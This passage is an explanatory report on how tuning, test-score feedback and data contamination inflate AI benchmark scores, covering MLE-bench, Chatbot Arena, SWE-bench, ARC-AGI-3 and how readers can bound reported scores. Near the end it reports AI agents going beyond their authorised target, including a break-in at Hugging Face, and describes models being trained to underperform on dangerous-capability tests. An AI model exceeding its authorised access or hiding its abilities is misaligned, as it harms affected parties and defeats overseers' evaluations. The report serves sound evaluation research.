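Syn-Ledger, a set of 320 artificial accounting tasks, provides cleaner evidence because Zhu and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves. For example, documents containing the answer tended to have short file names and to appear early in search results. HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points on 208 sealed tasks, but only 3.0 once the researchers had removed the shortcuts, so a held-out test alone would have overstated the gain almost fourfold. The 95% interval for the 8.7-point difference runs from 2.4 to 14.9.

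The planted shortcuts were strong, so this result shows that the problem can occur, not how common it is. Meta-Harness kept its small gain on the same tasks. On the sealed OfficeQA questions, the gain from HarnessEvolve rose from 1.3 to 2.6 points under the altered format. The large loss on OfficeQA came from one early harness.

### What an altered test cannot settle

If a gain disappears after a change, the harness is sensitive to that change but wasn't necessarily using a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that their early OfficeQA harness relied on the usual position of units and notes. But when they also moved the units and notes, as the Challenger had proposed, the average score stayed the same as with the renamed field alone (95% interval for the difference: −3.9 to 3.7 points). The harness may instead have been brittle. Brittleness matters if the search tool's output could change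 in real use, but it matters much less to a company that controls the format.

Searching for the most damaging change is also a form of repeated testing, so it tends to overstate the damage. In the third OfficeQA round, one change appeared to lower the score by 10.2 points on the questions used to find it, but by only 4.2 on new ones. On FinanceBench, another change lowered the score by 4.4 points on the questions used to find it but raised it slightly on new ones. An auditor who tries many changes should confirm the worst one on new tasks before drawing conclusions.

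A harness can also pass the test when its gain disappears in the altered format. The harness that CHASE finally chose for OfficeQA had gained 4.1 points on the tuning questions in the original format and nothing in the altered one. It still passed because the rule allowed a loss of up to 5 points. On the sealed questions in the original format, it beat the untuned harness by only 0.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 5.3.

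An auditor also cannot try every possible change. Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the gain could come from shortcuts, but it applies only if some combination of the changes they tried would remove every shortcut, which nobody can verify on a real benchmark. Even if that condition holds, the formula's margin for 76 questions and two formats is at least 68 points at 95% confidence.

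Searching for harmful changes takes many tokens. CHASE used about 689 million during tuning on OfficeQA, compared with 224 million for Meta-Harness. Testing one known change takes only one extra run of each harness, so an auditor could start with a few obvious ones, such as shuffling answer options, renaming files or reordering search results. Zhu and colleagues made one such change by hand, reversing the order of the data columns in tables while keeping each header with its column. The final harness's 0.9-point lead on the sealed questions disappeared, and both harnesses scored 67.1%.

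## Running a leaderboard when some entrants use test scores

Auditing a system requires its code and logs, and maintainers of public leaderboards often have neither. In early 2026 this led to a dispute over the benchmark MLE-bench, where some entrants had let the test score influence their agents. The maintainers had to decide whether to list those results in the same table as everyone else's.

### A private test that anyone can grade

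OpenAI released MLE-bench in 2024 to measure how well AI agents do machine-learning engineering. It consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions, of which 22 are low complexity, 38 medium and 15 high. For each, the agent receives training data and a task description, builds a model and submits a file of predictions. The grader compares the agent's score with the original human leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. A bronze requires a place in the top 10% if at least 1,000 teams took part, or the top 40% if fewer than 250 did. The headline score is the share of competitions in which the agent wins any medal.

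*ScienceFlow* (2026), which presents one such agent, describes MLE-bench as the de facto standard for this kind of work and gives the reference result as 16.9%. By February 2026 the top entry had scored 77.78%. The scores can also matter for safety, because OpenAI's researchers suggested using the benchmark to measure model autonomy under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

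Kaggle doesn't supply the answers to its own test sets, so OpenAI's scripts split each competition's public training data into new training and test sets. Everyone who downloads the benchmark therefore has the test answers and the program that grades against them. The standard set-up gives the agent a server that checks only the format of its submission. But entrants run the agent on their own computers and send the maintainers the grading reports, so they can easily connect the grader to the agent.

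Such a connection is valuable because these agents produce many candidate solutions. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes the agents as search policies that repeatedly modify existing solutions. An agent without the test score has to choose among its candidates by validation score, and sometimes picks the wrong one.

### How three entrants used the test score

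LoongFlow used test scores more extensively than any other entrant whose use could be checked. *LoongFlow* (2025) describes an evolutionary search in which an agent plans a change, carries it out and summarises the result for later rounds. In February, hundredwz (2026) submitted the team's score of 62.66% in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. Another GitHub user, AtrixTang, read the published code and pointed out that it graded every round's predictions against the test answers and used the score to steer the search. A later critic added that the score influenced which solutions the agent built on and when it stopped.

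KAPSO, listed on the leaderboard as Leeroo with 50.67%, used the grader to decide when to stop. *KAPSO* (2026) discloses that a run ends after 24 hours, when it has spent $200, or as soon as the grading library reports any medal.

The third entrant, Disarray, had the highest score on the board, 77.78%. Its team disclosed that it used test feedback but published no code, so outsiders can't tell how the agent used that feedback.

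Stopping at the first medal can raise a score substantially, even though it reveals very little information. A run that submits up to ten solutions can stop at any of the ten or never, which makes 11 possible outcomes, or about 3.5 bits per competition. But those bits show which solution, if any, won a medal, and medals are exactly what the benchmark scores. Suppose that in 25 of the 75 competitions, each solution the agent produces has an independent 30% chance of a medal. Submitting one solution for each would win 7.5 medals on average, while stopping at the first medal in up to five tries would win about 21, raising the headline score by about 18 percentage points. Real solutions from one run resemble each other, so the gain would be smaller, and it would vanish if they all succeeded or failed together.

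Much of that gain may come from using the grader to choose among solutions, rather than from luck in the test data. The agent may have built a solution good enough for a medal, but might not have known to submit it without the grader. Its score is then closer to pass@k than to pass@1.

The board's scores don't give a clean estimate of how much test feedback helped. LoongFlow led MLEvolve and PiEvolve, neither of which was marked for leakage, by 1.33 points, or one competition. But it ran on Gemini 3 Flash, while they relied mainly on the larger Gemini 3 Pro.

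### The argument over LoongFlow

AtrixTang called LoongFlow's method equivalent to training on the test set. Kaggle competitors have to choose their final model without seeing the private score, so they risk choosing badly. An agent that sees the score avoids that risk, so its result measures how efficiently it can search a leaked answer key. The method also hides overfitting, because a solution fitted to the quirks of the test set scores well there. AtrixTang wrote that the method makes overfitting impossible, which is less accurate.

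A second user, JunnHuo, replied that nobody could tell whether entrants with unpublished code were doing the same thing. JunnHuo suggested leaderboard labels showing whether each entry's code was public and whether its method avoided test feedback. AtrixTang answered that disclosing an invalid method doesn't make it valid, and asked for a separate "Oracle / Skyline" track.

Joe Needham, one of the maintainers, noted that the board didn't require source code or full details of the method, though a column showed whether code was available. Needham accepted the LoongFlow entry on 20 February 2026. The maintainers then added Disarray, and later a leakage disclaimer. For a time, LoongFlow and Disarray were both in the main table, with ticks in the "Known Leakage" column. The maintainers ticked this column when entrants themselves reported using leaked test labels. Leeroo had no tick, although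 the KAPSO paper describes its stopping rule.

In March or later, another user posted a complaint on the project's GitHub page (issue 138), saying that the maintainers had moved LoongFlow and Disarray to a separate table called "Additional Submissions". The user objected that this punished the teams that had been open about their methods, while the maintainers presumed that teams with unpublished code had followed the rules. Of the 28 entries left in the main table, 15 had published a complete implementation, eight had published parts, and five had published neither code nor a technical report.

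The author also alleged that Famou-Agent, a main-table entrant from Baidu AI Cloud, had used test scores in much the same way as LoongFlow. Its three entries scored between 43.56% and 64.44%. In the example code that the author cites, the program grades each candidate on the test set, converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, and adds 1 for a bronze medal, 2 for silver or 3 for gold. The evolutionary search then favours candidates with a high total.

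The Famou-Agent team had said that its agent used "feedback solely from an independently partitioned validation set". *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the 43.56% result as an average over three runs, but its section on MLE-bench doesn't specify which data guided the search. The disputed code appears to be an example for a single competition, so it doesn't prove how the team produced its leaderboard scores. Logs of the grader calls from the leaderboard runs could establish whether test scores guided the search.

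### Is test feedback like a faster computer?

Issue 138 proposed returning to a single table, with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test feedback. Some entries ran for 12 hours and others for 36, and the best-equipped had up to seven times the computing power of the weakest. Some searched the web for winning solutions. The issue's author saw no reason to single out test feedback, because nobody had measured whether it mattered more than these other advantages.

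This is a good argument for more columns, but a weaker one for treating test feedback as just another resource. A company that buys a faster computer will also perform better on its next problem, but it can't get test answers for a problem that nobody has solved yet. Even if test feedback added only two points to a score and better hardware added twenty, the two points wouldn't carry over to new problems.

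The complaint about enforcement is harder to answer, because moving only the entrants who admit to using test scores gives later teams a reason not to admit it.

Other research also uses scores from the board. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six of seven selected competitions and compares this with leaderboard entries, including LoongFlow's five of seven. It also uses past leaderboard results to sort competitions by difficulty. Inflated entries could make a competition look easier than it is and make a newcomer without test feedback look worse by comparison. *Praxist* (2026) avoids the problem by doing its own runs of every system, on the same hardware and with the same grader. It leaves out a comparison with the public board because entries there follow different conventions.

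### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Entrants can also gain from repeated testing when the organiser keeps control of the test. On Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many versions privately before releasing one. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, plus 16 more on the separate leaderboard for vision models. Google had ten on the main board between January and March 2025, and academic labs had none.

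Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. To see how much picking the best of several entries could help, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the board's operator, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so their scores don't really differ. That is correct, but selection bias comes from this kind of noise. With a margin of about 21 points either way, the standard error is about 11. Reporting the higher of two identical models' scores would add 6 points on average, and reporting the highest of 27 would add about 22.

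The size of the effect depends on the number of votes. LMArena puts it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and a rough calculation for 50 equally good models with 3,000 votes each gives 14 points. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their paper gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. The simulated variants also differ in true quality, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model, which is a legitimate use of testing.

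Private testing also gives companies access to users' questions. When Singh and colleagues went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test designed to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. It still suggests that a steady supply of test questions can help, even without the scores.

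Singh and colleagues also describe private testing as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider can test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it publishes scores only for publicly available models. The programmer Simon Willison objected that an earlier version of this reply missed the main point, because a company can still test dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest.

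Chatbot Arena has an advantage over MLE-bench because it keeps receiving new votes. Votes cast after a model's release played no part in choosing it, so they gradually dilute the bias from that choice. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. But if the rating still includes 3,000 earlier votes with an 11-point bias, 2,000 new ones reduce the bias only to about 7 points. Calculating the rating from the new votes alone would remove the bias.

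### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban test feedback | Every score has the same meaning | Entrants can break the rule unseen |
| Separate track for those who use it | Keeps known cases out of the main ranking | Rewards silence |
| Columns beside the score | Readers can see differences in method and hardware | Entrants may fill them in wrongly, and many readers look only at the rank |
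| Maintainers run the final test | Entrants can't use a test they don't have | Expensive, and needs hidden or new data |
| Limit submissions and publish every score | Reduces the gain from choosing the best of many | Useless if entrants have the grader at home |

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. This could work because only LMArena can collect the votes. But on MLE-bench, an entrant could privately run the grader a thousand times and submit once. The Ladder, which publishes a new score only after a clear improvement, also requires that only the organiser has the answers.

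A contest on the AIcrowd platform combines a submission limit with new tests. Its organisers explain in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that they first score all entries on 50 public and 50 private neural networks. Each team then picks at most two submissions, and the organisers run those on newly generated networks. Even if a team's better result counts, having two equally good entries adds only about half a standard error to its score. New tests are easy to make when a program can generate them, but nobody can generate 75 new Kaggle competitions.

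MLE-bench's maintainers could divide the existing Kaggle data again with a secret random seed and retrain the submitted solutions on the new split. Entrants would still have all the labels but wouldn't know which examples would count. The maintainers could start with LoongFlow, whose team has published the code its agent wrote for the competitions in which it won medals. Retraining would test the solutions but not the agent's ability to find them without the test score. To test that, the maintainers would have to run the agent itself. Three runs on all 75 competitions, at up to 24 hours each, could take up to 5,400 hours of computing per entry, plus any charges for the language model. The isolated evaluation server described earlier would keep the answers out of reach during those runs.

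Reading an entrant's code takes far fewer resources, and it was enough to find the feedback loop in LoongFlow. The maintainers could therefore sort entries by whether someone has checked them, instead of by whether the entrant has admitted to using test scores. On MLE-bench, an entry with no published code would count as unverified, and a team that disclosed its method would no longer be worse off than one that said nothing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* makes a similar distinction. It accepts self-reported scores on public tasks, while ARC Prize runs and verifies results on its semi-private sets.

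Columns would still be useful within each group if each recorded the answer to a precise question. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) gives the kind of answer readers need by stating that the score belongs to the solution the agent itself returned and that the test scores were calculated offline. Another column should record how often the developers looked at test results between versions of the agent, since they can do this even when the grader is kept out of each run.

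### An audit trail for the benchmark itself

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a broader rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, precautions against leakage and the remaining uncertainty. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show a separate score for those tasks. Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard when they advertise scores on their own private benchmarks.

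Ganhotra's main example is coding. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it found that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published the overall finding but not which tasks had failed, so outsiders can't recalculate older scores with the broken tasks removed.

MLE-bench's maintainers have already published part of such a record, a list of four competitions in which the supplied files leak information about the answers. In one, the task is to predict whether strangers online will give someone a free pizza, and a field with the giver's username reveals the outcome. To avoid invalidating existing entries, the maintainers postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark and asked entrants to keep including the faulty competitions until then. The four competitions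 can contribute up to 5.3 points to a score, four times LoongFlow's lead over the next two entries. For entrants who have already supplied a result for each competition, a second score on the other 71 would require no new runs.

Ganhotra's list mostly concerns the benchmark, so it wouldn't by itself have exposed an entrant's use of test scores. To expose that, the trail would also need each entrant's log of every call to the grader, including when it happened and what the agent received. An entrant who controls the computer could falsify the log, but doing so is more serious than leaving a method undescribed, and anyone who reran the published code could compare that run with the log.

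## Reading a reported score when no safeguard is described

Most people who read a score cannot see the code or logs behind it. They have only a launch post, a paper or a row in a table, which may not mention tuning. They can still work out what conclusions the score supports by asking questions and, where an answer is missing, calculating how much the missing information could matter.

### Seven questions

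1. Is there a score on tasks that nobody used for tuning or selection? If so, start there, because it makes most of the other answers less important.
2. Which tasks did the developer tune on? A count or a list is best. The name of a split isn't enough, because benchmark makers don't all mean the same thing by "train".
3. What did the optimiser see from those tasks? It may have received worked answers, a pass or fail for each task, or only an overall score.
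4. Who ran the checker? A developer who has the answers can test as often as they like.
5. How many candidates did the developer try, counting abandoned searches?
6. How did the developer choose the winner? If they used the reported score to choose it, that score is probably too high.
7. Did the comparison system get the same number of attempts, the same harness and a similar amount of tuning?

Developers rarely publish how many candidate versions they scored, but the number of tasks limits how much picking the best one can raise the score by luck. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a system that solves 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points. Picking the best of ten equally good, independent versions would add about 2.8 points, and picking the best of a thousand about 5.8. So a two-point lead could easily be luck. A 15-point lead needs another explanation, such as a better system, leaked answers,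 or a long search in which each version built on earlier results.

The answers determine the strongest claim that a score can support.

| What the reader can establish | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| The checker's verdicts guided the system while it worked on the scored tasks | This system solved these tasks with feedback |
| The checker picked the best of *k* attempts | At least one of *k* attempts succeeds on this share of these tasks |
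| The developer tuned on every task, then froze the system and ran it again | The system solves this share of these particular tasks in one attempt |
| The developer tuned on a known number of tasks and scored all of them | The rate on the other tasks is at least the floor calculated below |
| The scored tasks served only to choose the winner | The system will probably do a little worse than this on new tasks |
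| The score comes from a held-out test | It will do about this well on new tasks from the same source |
| The tuned system also beat the original on tasks from another source | The tuning helps beyond the original benchmark |
| Only the score | Some version of the system got this score under the developer's conditions |

### Calculating a floor

Suppose a developer tuned on *m* of a benchmark's *n* tasks and published only the score *S* on all of them. The system passed *nS* tasks. At most *m* of those passes came from the tuned tasks, so at least *nS* − *m* came from the others. The success rate on the others is therefore at least

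(*nS* − *m*) / (*n* − *m*).

The earlier example had 100 tasks, 40 of them tuned, and a score of 62%. If the system passed all 40 tuned tasks, its pass rate on the other 60 was (62 − 40)/60, or about 37%, which is the floor. The rate is at most 62% if the system did no worse on the tuned tasks than on the rest. If the developer also reports that the system solved 80% of the tuned tasks, the reader can calculate the exact rate. The tuned tasks account for 32 passes, so the other 60 tasks account for 30, a rate of 50%.

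| Tuned tasks out of 100 | Floor if the score is 62% | Floor if the score is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 89% |
| 20 | 53% | 88% |
| 40 | 37% | 83% |
| 60 | 5% | 75% |
| 100 | None | None |

The formula is most useful when the score is high and the tuned share is small. It gives no information about a score from a search that used every task, such as the Meta-Harness result on Terminal-Bench. A company can also use the formula to set a minimum score. If it wants proof of a 60% success rate on the 60 untuned tasks, it needs 36 passes there. If all 40 tuned tasks might have passed, the published score has to be at least 76%.

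The floor applies to the 60 tasks the developer didn't tune on, and it may not hold for new tasks. With 60 tasks and a rate of 37%, the usual margin of error is about 12 points either way. If the developer didn't choose the tuned tasks at random, the other 60 might be unusually easy. And if the developer picked the winning version by its score on all 100 tasks, the choice depended partly on those 60, so even the floor may be too high for new tasks.

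### Why there is no standard discount

No fixed discount, such as ten points, suits every score that comes without a safeguard. In the cases described earlier, the excess was typically under a point for the leaders of Kaggle contests and often 5 to 20 points in prompt searches. At Infineon, both models got every value right without the leaked answers, so any discount would have been wrong.

Silence about tuning isn't evidence of leakage either, because the known cases don't show that developers with leaky scores keep quiet much more often than developers with clean ones. The entrants that MLE-bench's maintainers marked for leakage had reported it themselves. Developers may leave out the details of clean tuning because nobody asked for them, or fail to mention a leak because they don't know about it. A reader who finds no description of tuning should treat the score as unverified, using the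 last row of the table of claims, and ask the developer for the missing information if a decision depends on the score.

### Test questions labelled "train"

The developers of Soofi S, an open German and English model funded by the German government, published a benchmark score without knowing that their training data contained test questions. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that one of their training datasets, QA-base, was supposed to contain rephrased questions from the training splits of 25 benchmarks. But the science benchmark GPQA has no training split. Its makers published the whole test as a single split, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The program that built QA-base selected splits by name, so it picked up the GPQA test questions, including the Diamond subset, in English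 and in machine-translated German.

The team tracked the model's scores during this stage of training and saw nothing odd. The GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the leaked questions entered the training data. Over the same period, scores rose by 18.3 points on the coding benchmark HumanEval and by 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics questions. All of QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for this stage. People outside the project discovered the leak by reading the published dataset, and The Decoder reported the consortium's disclosure on 24 July 2026.

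The floor formula doesn't help with the 43.4% score, because the leak apparently covered the whole test. Some of the 11-point rise may be real, since the model was also improving on other benchmarks. To find out how much, the team would have to repeat this stage of training without the leaked questions. Droste and colleagues withdrew the score and recalculated the averages without GPQA for every model in their comparison. They also found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, which they had never used for testing, and disclosed it so that nobody would misread Soofi's scores on them.

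To prevent a repeat, they now check every split against a list based on the benchmark's original publication and search the training data for phrases that overlap with their tests. The list is probably the better protection, because rephrased and translated questions may share few exact phrases with the originals.

### A codebase in the training data

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses a similar accident in a footnote. An earlier snapshot of Cursor's code got into the training data for the model, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI. According to the footnote, this gives Grok 4.5 an advantage on Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, but the "exact impact is unclear". The post therefore leaves out the CursorBench result, though Cursor's product page includes the benchmark among its results.

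Training on the code may not have exposed the model to the answers. A snapshot from before a bug was fixed would make the model familiar with the files, while a later one might contain the fix. The footnote gives neither the snapshot's date nor the number of affected tasks, so readers can't calculate a minimum for the score. The strongest claim the score supports is that Grok 4.5 solved this share of the tasks after training on related code. That might be a fair guide for Cursor's own engineers, who work on that code, but not for its customers.

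The footnote doesn't cast doubt on the other benchmarks in the post, but according to another footnote, rival models' scores on two of them, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, are self-reported. A careful reader would therefore check whether the rivals used comparable harnesses and numbers of attempts before relying on a small lead.

### Two opposite errors in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons for dropping this benchmark of 500 bug fixes. The first is that many of its tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI had engineers examine the 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the task hadn't asked for.

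The second reason is contamination. The tasks come from 12 public code repositories that many model developers train on. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to draw out anything they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted verbatim a comment from another fix, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a third from little more than the task's identifier. GPT-5 had the official fixes and could have leaked them in its prompts, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the published examples.

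These two faults push scores in opposite directions. The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, so if all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score about 84%. Contamination can supply the missing knowledge. One test required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, equivalent to 6.2 points. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

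The floor formula can show how much contamination would change a conclusion. If the 31 near-impossible tasks were the only ones affected, a model with a score of 80.9% would still have solved at least 79.6% of the others. Its rate on unaffected tasks would fall below 70% only if it had solved more than about 180 tasks through contamination. OpenAI's examples show that models have memorized some tasks, but not how many, so either is possible. A large difference between an old model and a new one probably still reflects real progress, but a difference of two or three points between leading models is little evidence that one is better.

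SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI first recommended, also turned out to have broken tasks, so readers should ask the same questions about a benchmark's successor.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a special test setup to get this score. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, a figure from ARC Prize that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The evidence points to a cause other than leakage for the 30-point gain from adapting the setup.

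The change began with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI switched on two settings that it already uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. One keeps the earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

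This was tuning, because OpenAI's researchers found the problem by reading failed attempts. But two on-off settings have only four combinations, or 2 bits, which is too few to store solutions to particular games. By contrast, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

ARC Prize later tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on semi-private games, separate from the public ones. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its policy is to report record scores only on semi-private or private tasks, to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one, which preserves reasoning and uses compaction. The adapted runs covered six levels of reasoning effort and scored between 96.7%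 and 99.9%, so picking the best added about three points at most. Extra spending doesn't explain the difference either, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface. The adapted harness measures what a model can do with the memory features its provider built for it, which is closer to what a ChatGPT or Codex user gets. Each score supports a claim about new games of the same kind, as long as the claim names the harness.

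Comparing scores from different setups is a mistake. The results table shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, without naming the setup. The gain on the standard harness was about 55 points, not the 92 points the table implies. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's effect. With nearly the same settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the public games, so the newer model must account for much of the improvement.

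### Which way the error runs in safety tests

An inflated score usually overstates danger on a test of dangerous skills and safety on a test of honesty or harmlessness. This assumes the developer was trying to raise the score, but on a test of dangerous skills they may prefer a low one. A developer who knows the tasks can train the model to fail them without losing the underlying skill, and the leak then hides the danger.

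METR, formerly ARC Evals, listed this kind of gaming as a reason for evaluators to work actively at bringing out a model's abilities. Its guidelines from March 2024 describe a way to do this without fitting the system to the test. The evaluators improve the model and its tools on a development suite, then take the score from a separate test suite. They sort the failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A bug that cuts off the instructions is one example, and a refusal that a little training would remove is another. Evaluators fix these even when they first appear in the final test, or count the run as a success.
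- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators may work on these only with the development suite.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks but may hurt on others. Evaluators can treat these in either way.

Repairing failures during the final test breaks the usual rule for a held-out test and can only raise the score, but it makes sense when the main worry is missing a dangerous ability. The guidelines also recommend collecting specific evidence of memorisation before excluding a task with a high score. A reader who automatically discounts a high score on a test of dangerous skills could miss a real ability, which is the error this advice is meant to prevent.

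Overfitting can also lower the test score, making a system look less capable than it is. If the development score is much higher than the test score, METR's guidelines suggest also testing an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way.

For tests of harmlessness, the floor is more useful when restated as a limit on failures. If a model fails a share *F* of all *n* cases and its training included *m* of them, every failure might be among the other cases, so the failure rate there could be as high as *F* × *n*/(*n* − *m*). Suppose a model complies with 5% of 200 harmful requests, and its training included 100 of them. It may have complied with up to 10% of the other 100. The floor of 90% is only five points below the reported score of 95%, but it means the model could comply with requests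 it hasn't trained on at twice the reported rate.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a result of this kind. OpenAI built a test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, to measure whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI states that Sol ran without its production safeguards, but the comparison doesn't indicate whether Astra did. It also omits the number of cases and how closely Astra's training resembled them.

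Those answers matter a lot. Zero failures in 100 unfamiliar cases would mean the true failure rate is probably below about 3%, while zero in 20 would allow a rate of up to about 14%. If Astra had trained on close copies of every case, the result would show that the training worked on those cases, but not how Astra behaves in other situations. The July incident came before Astra's release, so it could have shaped both the training and the test. Using it for both would be a sensible response to a serious failure, but it would make it more important to test Astra on new scenarios unlike any used in training.
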